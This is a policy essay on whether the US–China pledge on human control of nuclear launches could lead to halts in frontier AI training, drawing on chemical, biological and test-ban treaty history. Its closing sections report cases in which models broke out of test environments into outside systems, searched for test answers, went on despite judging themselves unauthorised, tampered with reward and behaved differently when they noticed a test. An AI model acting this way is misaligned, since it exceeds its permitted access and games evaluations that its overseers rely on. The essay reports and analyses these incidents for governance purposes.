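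Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding supports the same reading. In the interview that Reuters reported, he said the rule on human involvement had "nothing to do with competition". He was talking about major military operations in general, not the Lima sentence. But if a rule for all major operations doesn't affect the competition, a rule for nuclear weapons alone shouldn't either.

China's behaviour before Lima is the main evidence that the agreement was not easy. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate and that, with Beijing, "there is no such thing as low-hanging fruit". He explains that Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so a separate deal with Washington would show that Beijing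 and Moscow differed. Nover adds that China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months. In Lima, a reporter asked Sullivan whether China had changed its position since it refused to sign in Seoul. Sullivan replied only that the two countries did not have this agreement at their summit in Woodside, California, a year earlier, and now they did.

These difficulties came from making the promise in public, but an agreement's depth depends on how much a country must give up to keep it. China may have risked some friction with Russia, and it gave the United States a diplomatic success, but no one has shown that its armed forces had to give up a system or a plan. The year of negotiation is good evidence that agreements with China take patience, and a training halt would presumably take more. But the length of the negotiation doesn't show that China had wanted to automate its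 launch decisions and gave up the idea.

A few American writers have wanted to automate their country's nuclear response. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks*, a national security publication, that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an automated system with preset responses, because new weapons would leave a president too little time to respond. Sullivan's remark that it would be hard to find a reasonable person who favours AI control is a little too sweeping. Their proposal did not become policy, but its reasoning resembles the fear behind the Soviet Perimeter system, and a government with that fear might value delegation at more than 0.

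The launch ban was easy for both countries to accept in 2024 because they were confident that enough people and weapons would survive an attack to retaliate. More accurate or faster missiles could weaken that confidence. The ban would then become a deep agreement, one that some government would want to break, and nobody would be able to check whether it had.

### Whether the ban is a first step

An easy agreement could still be useful if it helped countries reach harder ones. Sullivan told the reporters in Lima that "you need to start somewhere" and build from basic principles. He added that he was not predicting further steps and that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurances about this one. He is more hopeful in his later article. He thinks the Lima sentence showed that the two countries could manage risks together while they competed, and he wants regular talks between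 senior officials to build on it.

Sullivan compares the task with nuclear arms control, which took years to develop its rules and testing methods and decades of diplomacy to maintain them. He expects AI to be harder because private companies develop it, terrorists could use it, and experts disagree about whether it will spread slowly like other technologies or surpass human abilities within a few years. He does not propose a training halt, and he says he worked hard in office to keep the American lead. He hopes to build on the launch ban by finding a way for two competitors to manage danger, which could but need not include limits on training.

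Others have gone further. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student essay by Charlie Andrade and a runner-up in the journal's annual contest, treats Lima as the starting point for mandatory shared tests of frontier models before release. Andrade argues that a rule could reach every organisation working at the frontier because the two countries have only about two dozen, whereas tariffs had to cover tens of thousands of exporters. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official whom MacCarthy and Schonander quote, wants an agreement that would constrain China's AI development and put "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". That is closer to a training limit than anything Sullivan suggests. Scher and colleagues also begin their much stricter plan with confidence-building.

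Trust built through an easy agreement would help two governments halt training together only if both already feared their own systems. The usual argument for a first step is that officials get to know one another, learn to use the same terms and set up channels that they can later use for harder subjects. In the training game, this could raise *q*, the probability that each government assigns to the other's halting. But when training alone is worth 4, a government that wants to win does better by training even if it is certain that its rival will halt.

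MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expect much less from the talks and think it would be a mistake to ask for more. They want technical experts from both governments to share methods for finding and reducing particular dangers, such as AI-assisted hacking. Each country would then act on what it learned without waiting for the other to do the same. Red lines might come later, once the two sides trust each other more. They suggest the Lima statement could be a model for any understandings from the talks, because each side announced a restraint it had chosen for itself.

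That approach would probably produce lasting agreements, for the reason Downs and colleagues give. But it would leave out the conditional promise that a training halt depends on. In the version of the game with fear on both sides, a government wants to halt only if its rival halts too, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not want either country to make its safety measures conditional on the other's. Their programme could spread good testing methods and make accidents less likely, but even if it went exactly as they wish, it would never lead to a halt.

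Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, has a simpler reason to doubt that the two governments will agree to much. She told ABC News that both want to avoid a catastrophe, but both have also praised AI as a way to compete, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together". Other analysts in the same report thought modest steps were possible and might lead to closer diplomatic ties.

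Easy agreements might also take the place of hard ones. Leaders can present a promise about nuclear weapons as proof that they have dealt with AI risk, and officials who spend a year on one sentence have less time for anything else. Downs and colleagues worried similarly that states which followed the managerial school's advice would confine themselves to shallow treaties. There is little evidence that the launch ban had such an effect. Neither government was negotiating a limit on training in 2024, so the Lima sentence did not displace one. The risk is greater now that a dialogue exists, because every session can end with another statement about human control.

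### What has followed since November 2024

The Lima sentence does not seem to have built momentum by itself. After Lima, the United States and China next agreed to hold a government dialogue only in May 2026, when Trump visited Xi in Beijing. They had already held a session on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024, before Lima. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts to that session and China sent political and foreign policy officials.

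MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of the talks to Anthropic's announcement on 7 April 2026 that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software weaknesses and that it would not release the model to the public. The announcement gave both governments a specific danger to discuss. By this account, the talks restarted because of fear of what a new model could do rather than trust left over from Lima. The change of American president could also explain part of the delay, so eighteen months of silence does not prove that the launch ban had no influence.

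The following June, the American government also showed that it was prepared to restrict access to AI models, even when this hurt an American developer. It ordered Anthropic to limit foreign access to its strongest models, and the company withdrew one of them from public use for a time. But the order left Anthropic free to train a stronger model.

The supporters' best evidence is shared vocabulary. In its report on Xi's September visit to Washington, the Chinese government said that AI "must be kept under human control", which Lonergan hears as an echo of the Lima sentence. Bessent used similar language in a speech on 10 November. According to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange practices for keeping "human judgment firmly in command" of the technology. The phrase has therefore remained in use after a change of president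 and now applies to more than nuclear weapons. It has also become vaguer, because nobody has said what a developer would have to do to keep a model under control.

The working channels have produced less. Lonergan classes the dialogue and the incident channel, agreed in September, as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to improve communication between rivals. She points out that they are not arms control, because they would not restrain innovation in either country and have no means of enforcement or verification. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported two days before the Shenzhen summit that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported in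 the same month a plan to share methods for testing models. That plan looks more promising, since a trigger for halting training would need a test that both countries accept.

Trust has not visibly grown. Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips in the week of the Shenzhen summit, including chips that Chinese companies can rent in overseas data centres. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the improvement in relations. Such controls are meant to slow training in China while it continues in the United States. In the terms of the game, the United States is trying to become the lone trainer, which makes sense only if it values that position more than a joint halt or does not believe a joint halt is possible.

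Some people who take the launch ban seriously as a first step expect it to lead to something other than a halt to frontier training. Perry World House has begun a project to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that both China and the United States might accept. It hopes that interest in AI risk can revive nuclear diplomacy after the New START treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. It argues that, for this purpose, how fast armed forces adopt AI matters more than how fast AI improves. If that is right, the launch ban could lead to better rules for warning centres and crisis communication without slowing frontier training. The trilateral dialogue on nuclear risk announced in Shenzhen would fit this path well.

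### What would count as a step towards training limits

Downs and colleagues' measure of depth is also a way to judge what the two governments do next. A step towards a training limit should require a government to give up something it would otherwise have kept, and should concern how developers build models or how capable the models are. Possible developments differ considerably on both counts.

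| Possible development | What each government would give up | Relevance to a training halt |
|---|---|---|
| Another statement about human control | Almost nothing | None without a definition of control |
| An exchange of methods for testing models | Some technical knowledge | Could supply the test for a trigger |
| An agreed test score that obliges a country to warn the other | The freedom to keep an alarming result secret | Sets a common threshold, without a duty to stop |
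| Advance notice of the largest training runs | Commercial and possibly military secrets | Lets each country follow the other's progress |
| A delay to a planned training run if the rival delays one too | Part of a lead, or a chance to catch up | Is itself a short halt |

The exchange of testing methods is the most demanding item that either government has publicly proposed. Its significance is limited, because two countries can use the same test and both continue training whatever the result. An agreed score would be more informative, because the negotiators would have to decide which capability worried them both, and a government that agreed to report its own model's result would be admitting that its model might be the dangerous one.

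A government could also provide evidence without any agreement. If the United States or China stopped a large training run at home because officials feared the resulting model, while its rival was still training, that would suggest the payoff for training had fallen below the payoff for halting. The evidence would be stronger if the developer had the money and chips to continue, since companies also abandon projects for commercial reasons.

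A short joint delay would not by itself show that the launch ban had helped cause it, because another model like Mythos could frighten both governments into acting regardless of what was said in Lima. Better evidence would be a negotiating record in which officials used the Lima wording to define a limit on training, or a channel set up for military incidents that was later used to send notices of training runs. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expects them to discuss import duties and the tariff truce.

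## Weapons treaties that began as bans on use

States have twice turned a ban on using a weapon into a ban on making it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 outlawed chemical and biological warfare but left countries free to own the weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 then outlawed development, production and stockpiling. These treaties are a stronger precedent than the de-targeting pledges for turning the launch ban into a limit on training. But other bans on use have remained only bans on use, and states have also limited the development of a weapon without restricting its use.

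| Agreement | Use | Development and possession | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol (1925) | Banned in war between parties | Allowed | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Banned by implication, since a user must first possess the weapon | Banned | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Banned | Banned | Declarations and inspections |
| Environmental modification convention (1977) | Banned if hostile and the effects are large enough | Allowed | Complaints to the UN Security Council |
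| Blinding laser protocol (1995) | Banned for weapons designed to blind | Allowed, but parties may not transfer the weapons | None |
| Nuclear test bans (1963 to 1996) | Not covered | Limits on test explosions only | Seismic and other monitoring |

### Why the Geneva Protocol covered only use

Poison gas caused more than a million casualties and more than 100,000 deaths in the First World War, according to *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a history by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Diplomats considered limits on supply before they settled for a ban on use. Zanders (2025), a chapter also titled *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, traces the discussions from 1920. Military advisers to the League of Nations held that limits on peacetime production would not prevent use in war, and that a ban on laboratory research was out of the question. A subcommittee at the Washington Naval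 Conference agreed in 1922 that research into new gases "cannot be prohibited, restricted or supervised". It added that several war gases had too many peacetime uses for anyone to restrict their manufacture.

The League also considered openness. Lord Robert Cecil, one of its founders, wanted scientists everywhere to publish their discoveries about poison gas, because a weapon that everybody understood would be less useful. A League committee could not think of a way to persuade scientists to do this.

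In 1925, at a conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the American delegate Theodore Burton proposed to ban the export of gas for war. He acknowledged that someone would have to distinguish gases for war from gases for industry, and that countries without a chemical industry would be unable to arm themselves against countries that had one. The delegates solved neither problem. They concluded that a trade ban would achieve little without a ban on use, and they had no mandate to negotiate disarmament. So they signed a separate page-long declaration against using gas in war, which Poland persuaded them to extend to bacteria.

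The Protocol was what remained of a failed attempt to control supply. A training halt would revive the complaint about inequality, because countries that were behind when it began would have to stay behind.

### A promise not to strike first

The Protocol binds its parties only "as between themselves", so it never protected countries that had not joined. Many governments weakened it further by attaching conditions, called reservations, when they joined. France declared in 1926 that the Protocol would no longer bind it towards an enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, broke the rules. Britain, the Soviet Union and China made similar reservations. The Netherlands and later the United States kept the right to retaliate with chemical weapons but not biological ones, and Germany and Mexico made no reservations. For most major powers, the Protocol had become a promise not to use these weapons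 first.

Reserving the right to retaliate in kind gave countries a lawful reason to build the weapons whose use the Protocol banned, and they went on building them. In 1936 a German chemist looking for insecticides discovered tabun, the first nerve agent, and British insecticide research led to the far deadlier VX in the 1950s. By the end of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons, which the Protocol did not prohibit them from making.

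The ban on use had a mixed record too. Italy gassed Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936, although both countries were parties to the Protocol. Japan, which had not yet ratified it, used chemical and biological weapons in China, and Iraq used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran in the 1980s. Germany and the Western Allies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War, but fear of retaliation probably restrained them at least as much as the Protocol did. The United States had not ratified it either, which NTI attributes to lobbying by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry.

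### Germs in 1972, gas in 1993

The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned the use of both chemical and biological weapons. States agreed to outlaw possession of biological weapons in 1972, but did not do the same for chemical weapons until 1993. The Protocol cannot explain this 21-year gap, since it treated the two alike.

President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969, without waiting for a treaty. The weapons' limited military value, which is the usual explanation, accounts for only part of the decision. They act slowly, depend on the weather and may infect the attacker's own side, but secret American field trials had shown that they could kill on a huge scale, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The article finds it plausible that American planners feared hostile countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb", and that Nixon wanted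 to persuade those countries that germs were not worth the effort. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it stood to lose more from the spread of biological weapons than it could gain by keeping its own.

The Soviet Union at first insisted on a single treaty for chemical and biological weapons, but gave way in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. Its parties undertake "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, according to the summary of the first article in *Biological Weapons Convention* (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs).

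Nerve gas was harder to give up, because both alliances thought it might matter in a European war and neither would disarm without checking on the other. In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted inspections at short notice (1987), Iraq gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja (1988), and the Cold War began to end. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush committed the United States to giving up its claimed right to retaliate with chemical weapons once a treaty was in force. The Chemical Weapons Convention followed in 1993. It requires the parties to declare their stocks and factories, destroy them, and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

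Zanders credits the Protocol with laying the foundations for both conventions by making these weapons disreputable. That is probably partly true. When Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, he announced on the same day that he would send the Protocol back to the Senate, so he evidently saw the two steps as related. But the United States, which did more than any other government to bring about the 1972 convention, signed it before formally accepting the ban on use. It did not ratify the Protocol until 1975.

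### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union was one of three governments that kept the official copies of the Biological Weapons Convention. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian drug and vaccine organisation that secretly developed weapons. The whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, which the government blamed on contaminated meat. The outside world learned the extent of the programme only from defectors, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

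Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, compare five international security agreements to draw lessons for AI. They link the failure of the Biological Weapons Convention to its lack of inspections and its reliance on states' own reports. Without inspections, the United States also could not prove that it was complying, and a country that complies may look to its rival just like one that cheats. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of the Soviet bioweapons agency Biopreparat who left for America in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too.

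Inspectors might not have found Biopreparat either, since vaccine plants and weapons plants use much of the same equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than any treaty gives, yet they needed four years to get Iraq to admit that it had made biological weapons. In 2001, the United States rejected an inspection scheme that negotiators had produced for the convention. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States was concerned about proprietary information, a concern that AI companies would share.

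Inspections have strengthened the Chemical Weapons Convention but have not prevented every violation. By 2023 the OPCW had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes. Syria joined in 2013 but kept some of its weapons and used them again. The other members responded by suspending some of its rights.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The negotiators of 1925 could not separate war gases from industrial ones. League committees later solved this by classifying a substance according to what its owner intends to do with it. Both conventions adopted this rule, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion. Under the chemical convention's definition, as published by the OPCW, toxic chemicals are weapons "except where intended for purposes not prohibited", and the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes".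 The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against gas, and policing.

The second half of the definition makes the first half easier to verify, because inspectors can measure quantities but cannot see intentions. OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons* says that chlorine has very wide industrial uses and has also served recently as a weapon. A waterworks for 100,000 people might need about 15 tonnes a year. Storing that much there would need no explanation, but storing 500 tonnes would, and even a single tonne in an artillery depot would be suspicious. The criterion also covers chemicals not yet invented, which was one reason for adopting it, according to The Trench, Zanders's website.

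A general-purpose AI model passes this test too easily, because its developer can truthfully say that it is intended for medicine, farming, research and nearly everything else. The check on quantity fails as well. A town needs only so much chlorine to treat its water, but more training makes a model better at almost every peaceful task, so no amount of compute is too large for the declared purpose. A model can also be in peaceful and military use at the same time, whereas chlorine in a reservoir is not available to fill a shell.

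The criterion could still work for specialised systems, such as a model that a laboratory trains only on methods for making pathogens more contagious. It could also extend the launch ban in the way that the two conventions extended the Protocol. An invented clause might read:

> No Party shall develop, build or keep any system intended to decide on the use of nuclear weapons in place of a human.

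This clause would outlaw a fully automatic Perimeter and the timer script. It would not cover any frontier model, since no developer is known to train one for that purpose. The conventions of 1972 and 1993 extended the ban on using gas and germ weapons to making and keeping them. The launch ban applies to machines that decide on nuclear war, so extending it in the same way would ban making those machines, and frontier training could continue as before.

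The chemical convention does contain a limit that is closer to a training threshold. It lists the most dangerous chemicals in Schedule 1, and no country may hold more than one tonne of them in total, even for research or medicine. This limit depends on a chemical's properties, as a training threshold would depend on a model's capabilities. States could accept it because the listed chemicals have, in the words of WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), "little or no peaceful purpose". That reason would not apply to a similar list for AI, which would begin with the models that are most useful to everybody.

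### Bans on use that never spread

Armies had tried to use the weather as a weapon before states restricted the practice, as Juda (2009) notes in *Negotiating a treaty on environmental modification warfare*. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over the Ho Chi Minh Trail to lengthen the rainy season and wash out North Vietnamese supply routes. In July 1972, the United States renounced hostile climate modification, even if it later became feasible. FAS says the techniques had no major role in military planning at the time. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical draft treaties in August 1975, and the convention opened for signature in 1977.

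The ban is narrow. The International Committee of the Red Cross factsheet *1976 Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Hostile Use* (2026) explains that it forbids a technique only if a state uses it with hostile intent, it harms another party, and its effects are widespread, long-lasting or severe. "Widespread" means several hundred square kilometres, and "long-lasting" means months or about a season. Some states tried to remove these thresholds in the original talks and at later conferences, but UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* records that they never reached consensus.

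The convention does not limit research. Its parties even asked one another for the fullest possible exchange of information on developing environmental modification techniques, according to *Environmental modification ban faithfully observed, states parties declare*. They last held a review conference in 1992. When the UN asked in 2013 whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes.

States banned only the use of environmental modification, even though it had low military value and the United States had renounced it within three years of Nixon's decision on biological weapons. This counts against explaining the biological convention's broader ban by low military value and an American renunciation. States probably banned only use because the same methods bring rain to farmers. The lack of stockpiles for other countries to worry about may also have mattered.

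Blinding lasers existed before the ban on their use. Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* reports that in May 1995 Human Rights Watch identified ten American programmes, one of them close to production and able to burn a retina from 3,000 feet. The campaigners wanted to end research and development, but the resulting protocol bans only the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently. FAS notes that it does not prevent development or stockpiling and has no provision for verification. It also allows lasers that blind someone by accident, for example when soldiers aim them at an enemy's optical equipment.

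In October 1995, the month in which states adopted the protocol banning the use of blinding laser weapons, the US Army cancelled one that was close to production. Such a weapon has little value to an army that may not use it to blind people, so the ban on use also removed most of the reason to develop it. A ban on AI nuclear launch authority gives developers no such reason to stop training frontier models, because they earn their money from other uses of those models.

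### Limits on development without a ban on use

In 1963, by contrast, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but promised nothing about using them in war. Fallout from the tests had been turning up in milk and in children's teeth, and each side could detect the other's explosions from a distance. Underground tests were harder to detect and remained legal. The Soviet Union had offered to allow up to three inspections a year to verify a ban on them, but the United States wanted seven.

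In a 1974 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. This is the nearest equivalent in arms control to a limit on compute, because both set a number for one step in development, whatever the developer's purpose. The size of a test was hard to measure. Seismologists disagreed for years about how to calculate it from the tremor, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at the host's test site, and the treaty came into force two years later.

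A comprehensive test ban followed in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China signed but did not ratify it. The last announced American test was in 1992 and the last announced Chinese one in 1996.

These treaties slowed development much less than their supporters had hoped. The United States carried out most of its nuclear tests after the 1963 ban, by testing underground, and its laboratories now rely on supercomputer simulations to maintain their warheads. The treaties also favoured whoever was ahead. China denounced the 1963 ban as a fraud meant to preserve the great powers' monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the next year. It would have similar grounds for suspicion if the United States proposed a ceiling on AI training while American models were ahead.

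### Four conditions, applied to frontier training

The conversions of 1972 and 1993, and the bans that never expanded, suggest four conditions. These are informed guesses, because there are so few cases and two of them descend from the same Protocol.

| Condition | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Environmental modification | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading powers lose little by giving it up | Yes for the United States, no for the Soviet Union | Mostly, by 1990 | Yes | Mostly |
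| A definition separates it from peaceful work | Yes, by purpose and quantity | Yes, by purpose, quantity and lists | No | Partly |
| People condemn the thing itself | Yes | Yes | Weakly | Yes |
| States accept inspections | No | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Ban on possession, which the Soviet Union broke in secret | Ban on possession, with some violations | Ban on use | Ban on use and transfer |

The history of landmine treaties supports the view that a weapon's military value affects whether states will give it up. A 1980 protocol restricted how armies could use landmines, and in 1997 most of the world's governments banned them outright, but the United States, China and Russia did not join. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine made mines look useful again, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the ban.

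**Military and economic value.** Frontier training is furthest from meeting this condition, because both governments regard better models as a source of wealth and power. Such judgments can change. The American chemical industry fought the Geneva Protocol in the 1920s, but it later advised the negotiators of the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention and lobbied for its ratification. However, that industry did not depend on selling nerve gas the way AI companies depend on selling better models.

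A better argument for hope comes from the bacteriologists whom the League consulted for its 1924 report. They doubted that plague or cholera would be of much use in war, because an epidemic would cross borders and might continue after the fighting stopped. If governments came to think their own most capable models were as hard to contain, AI would meet the condition that made the American renunciation possible. However, the Soviet Union understood the risks of epidemics and still built biological weapons.

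A treaty can't define dangerous training by its purpose, but it can set a clear limit on the compute used in a run, much as the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Unlike the yield limit, the compute limit would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

The Geneva Protocol attached a stigma to gas itself, so an army that stockpiled it had to explain why. The launch ban condemns only one use of AI, and a general who would be appalled to see a model in charge of missiles may still use the same model to summarise reports. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) compared AI with cryptography, which also runs on general-purpose hardware, has many legitimate uses and can protect as well as harm, and suggested that controls on the two might turn out alike. The history of encryption suggests that the launch ban would not convert into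 a broader ban, since the United States relaxed most of its export controls on encryption in 2000, once businesses everywhere depended on it. The comparison fits frontier training less well, because training needs thousands of specialised chips.

**Inspection.** Those chips are the strongest part of the case for AI. A data centre large enough for a frontier run is difficult to conceal, even if small research clusters are not, whereas Biopreparat could hide among vaccine factories. The chemical convention also shows that a huge civilian industry can operate under inspection. Its rules for protecting trade secrets allow a company to cover sensitive equipment and log off its computers before the inspectors come in. A chemical plant can do that and still prove that it makes no nerve gas, but inspectors at a data centre would need to examine the computers themselves.

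Turning bans on use into broader bans was also slow, taking 47 years for biological weapons, 68 for chemical weapons and 17 for landmines. At the landmines' pace, the Lima commitment would lead to a limit on training in 2041. The first test ban, which did not grow out of a ban on use, took five years from the start of negotiations in 1958.

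## Training conditions based on losing human control of AI

Extending the launch ban as states extended the Geneva Protocol would not restrict frontier training. Negotiators could get further by arguing that humans must decide on nuclear launches because they must keep control of AI in general, a principle Xi has also stated. It would follow that a developer who is losing control of a model should stop training it. This is the most promising way to turn the launch ban into a trigger for halting training, because it leads to a condition about the model itself.

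Anyone who accepts that AI must always stay under human control should also accept that a machine must not order a nuclear strike. But a government can accept the rule about nuclear strikes for reasons that apply only to nuclear weapons, so accepting it does not commit the government to the broader principle.

"Control" also means something different in a launch ban than in a training condition. In Lima, the two presidents affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a decision that people can keep or give away. Loss of control concerns a system that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down. A general who connected a machine to the launch circuit but could switch it off at any time would break the launch ban without losing control of the machine. If a model escaped from its developer and mined cryptocurrency, people would have lost control of it, but no one would have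 broken the ban.

The two governments would therefore have to adopt the wider principle separately. Events in the summer of 2026 make it easier to judge whether that principle could produce a workable halt. Models from two leading companies broke into outsiders' computers, and both companies paused some of their training.

### The incidents of July 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were taking an internal test of hacking skill, with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products have. Many copies were working on separate tasks. OpenAI had not given them internet access or a way to communicate with one another, but they found both, and then searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

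A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the copies discussed with one another were among those 198. Some copies wrote that they were probably acting without authorisation but carried on, while others refused to take part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current capabilities make loss-of-control incidents possible.

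The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic reported that it began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. A week later it announced that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three incidents, the earliest in April. An outside testing company had mistakenly left an internet connection open, although Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had none. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet after the institute's testers deliberately gave it access. Meta disclosed a similar break-in at about the same time, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office.

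OpenAI and Anthropic paused some reinforcement learning, the stage of training where a model practises tasks and the training software strengthens the behaviour that scores well. The table is based on the companies' own accounts, chiefly OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
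|---|---|---|
| What set off the pause | The Hugging Face incident, and test results for a coming model, Astra | The three incidents and the British one |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models |
| How long it lasted | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | "Several weeks" |
| What ended it | New requirements for isolation, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour | A new automatic monitor |
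| What stayed paused | Some smaller experimental runs | Some high-risk training tasks |

OpenAI's two reasons are hard to separate. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking ability, a threshold in its internal safety policy. The policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that level, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company told journalists that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) places the two-week pause after the incident and says it was meant to secure the training systems, so the incident probably prompted the pause.

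In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run four days earlier. Its policy allows this because the pause at the threshold is meant to gain time for safeguards. A government that copied the policy into a treaty would get a delay of a few weeks.

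The companies did not coordinate their pauses. Days before OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic was insisting that its safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic announced its pause on 31 August, when most of the training had already resumed. A rival government that relied on public statements would have learned of that pause too late to verify it.

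### Three draft clauses

Each of these invented clauses derives a duty to stop training from the principle that humans must keep control of AI.

> If tests show that a model in training can evade its operators' monitoring or keep them from stopping it, its developer shall within 48 hours halt the training of that model and of any more capable model. The same duty applies if tests show that a model in training could, without human direction, break into a Party's nuclear command networks or deceive that Party's officials about an attack. No developer shall begin or continue a training run above 10^26 FLOP until it has shown, by the standard in Annex B, that its operators will be able to control the model.

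| | Evasion | Intrusion | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it follow from the launch ban's principle? | Yes, if the principle covers all AI | Yes, and it protects the launch ban directly | Yes, if control includes being able to evaluate a model |
| Can testers measure it during training? | Partly | Hacking on substitute targets, yes; deception, hardly | Only with limited confidence |
| Would both states want to be without the capability? | Yes | No | They want control, but also the models that the clause would block |
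| Does it stop training? | Yes, until the developer repairs its safeguards | On paper, though limits on access are likelier | Yes, before the run starts |

### A model that evades its operators

Both governments could want the evasion clause, since no general or chief executive has a use for a model that doesn't shut down when told to. But the word "can" in the clause is ambiguous. Testers could measure what a model tries to do or what it is able to do, and the two measurements may give opposite results.

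OpenAI has published tests of what its models try to do. One test, based on the Hugging Face incident, gives a model extremely hard hacking tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 per cent of tests. Astra never did, though it is much better at hacking. A halt based on this test would have stopped the weaker model but not the stronger one.

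The score also depends on how OpenAI sets up the model. In a similar test, the tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. Negotiators would have to agree on which set-up counts, and a model in training is not yet part of a public product.

Anthropic found that the quality of the training tasks also matters. It deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations, the trained model tried to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, misbehaved less. A developer that failed the evasion test might therefore pass it by fixing its training tasks, without making the model less capable.

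To measure ability instead, testers would instruct a model to break out of its enclosure and see whether it succeeds. The result would depend on the enclosure's strength as well as the model's skill, so a developer could build a stronger enclosure and continue training. Both companies did roughly this in August. The clause would encourage good security, which is worth having, but capability could keep rising as long as the enclosures were strong enough. If a model could escape any enclosure people could build, it could presumably get into well-defended networks too, and the evasion clause would then forbid a skill that both armed forces want.

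### Models that notice a test

All these results come from tests, and a model may act differently when it has signs that it is being tested. In Anthropic's incidents, the models had been told that their surroundings were simulated. When they later met evidence of the real internet, they may have interpreted it to fit this assumption, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. They attacked real systems, possibly treating the attacks as part of an exercise. A model could also behave well because it recognises a test, and so pass without being safe. Test scores may therefore overstate or understate the danger.

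Anthropic has not determined how much its models had worked out. It is rerunning the situations with small changes and examining the models' internal activity.

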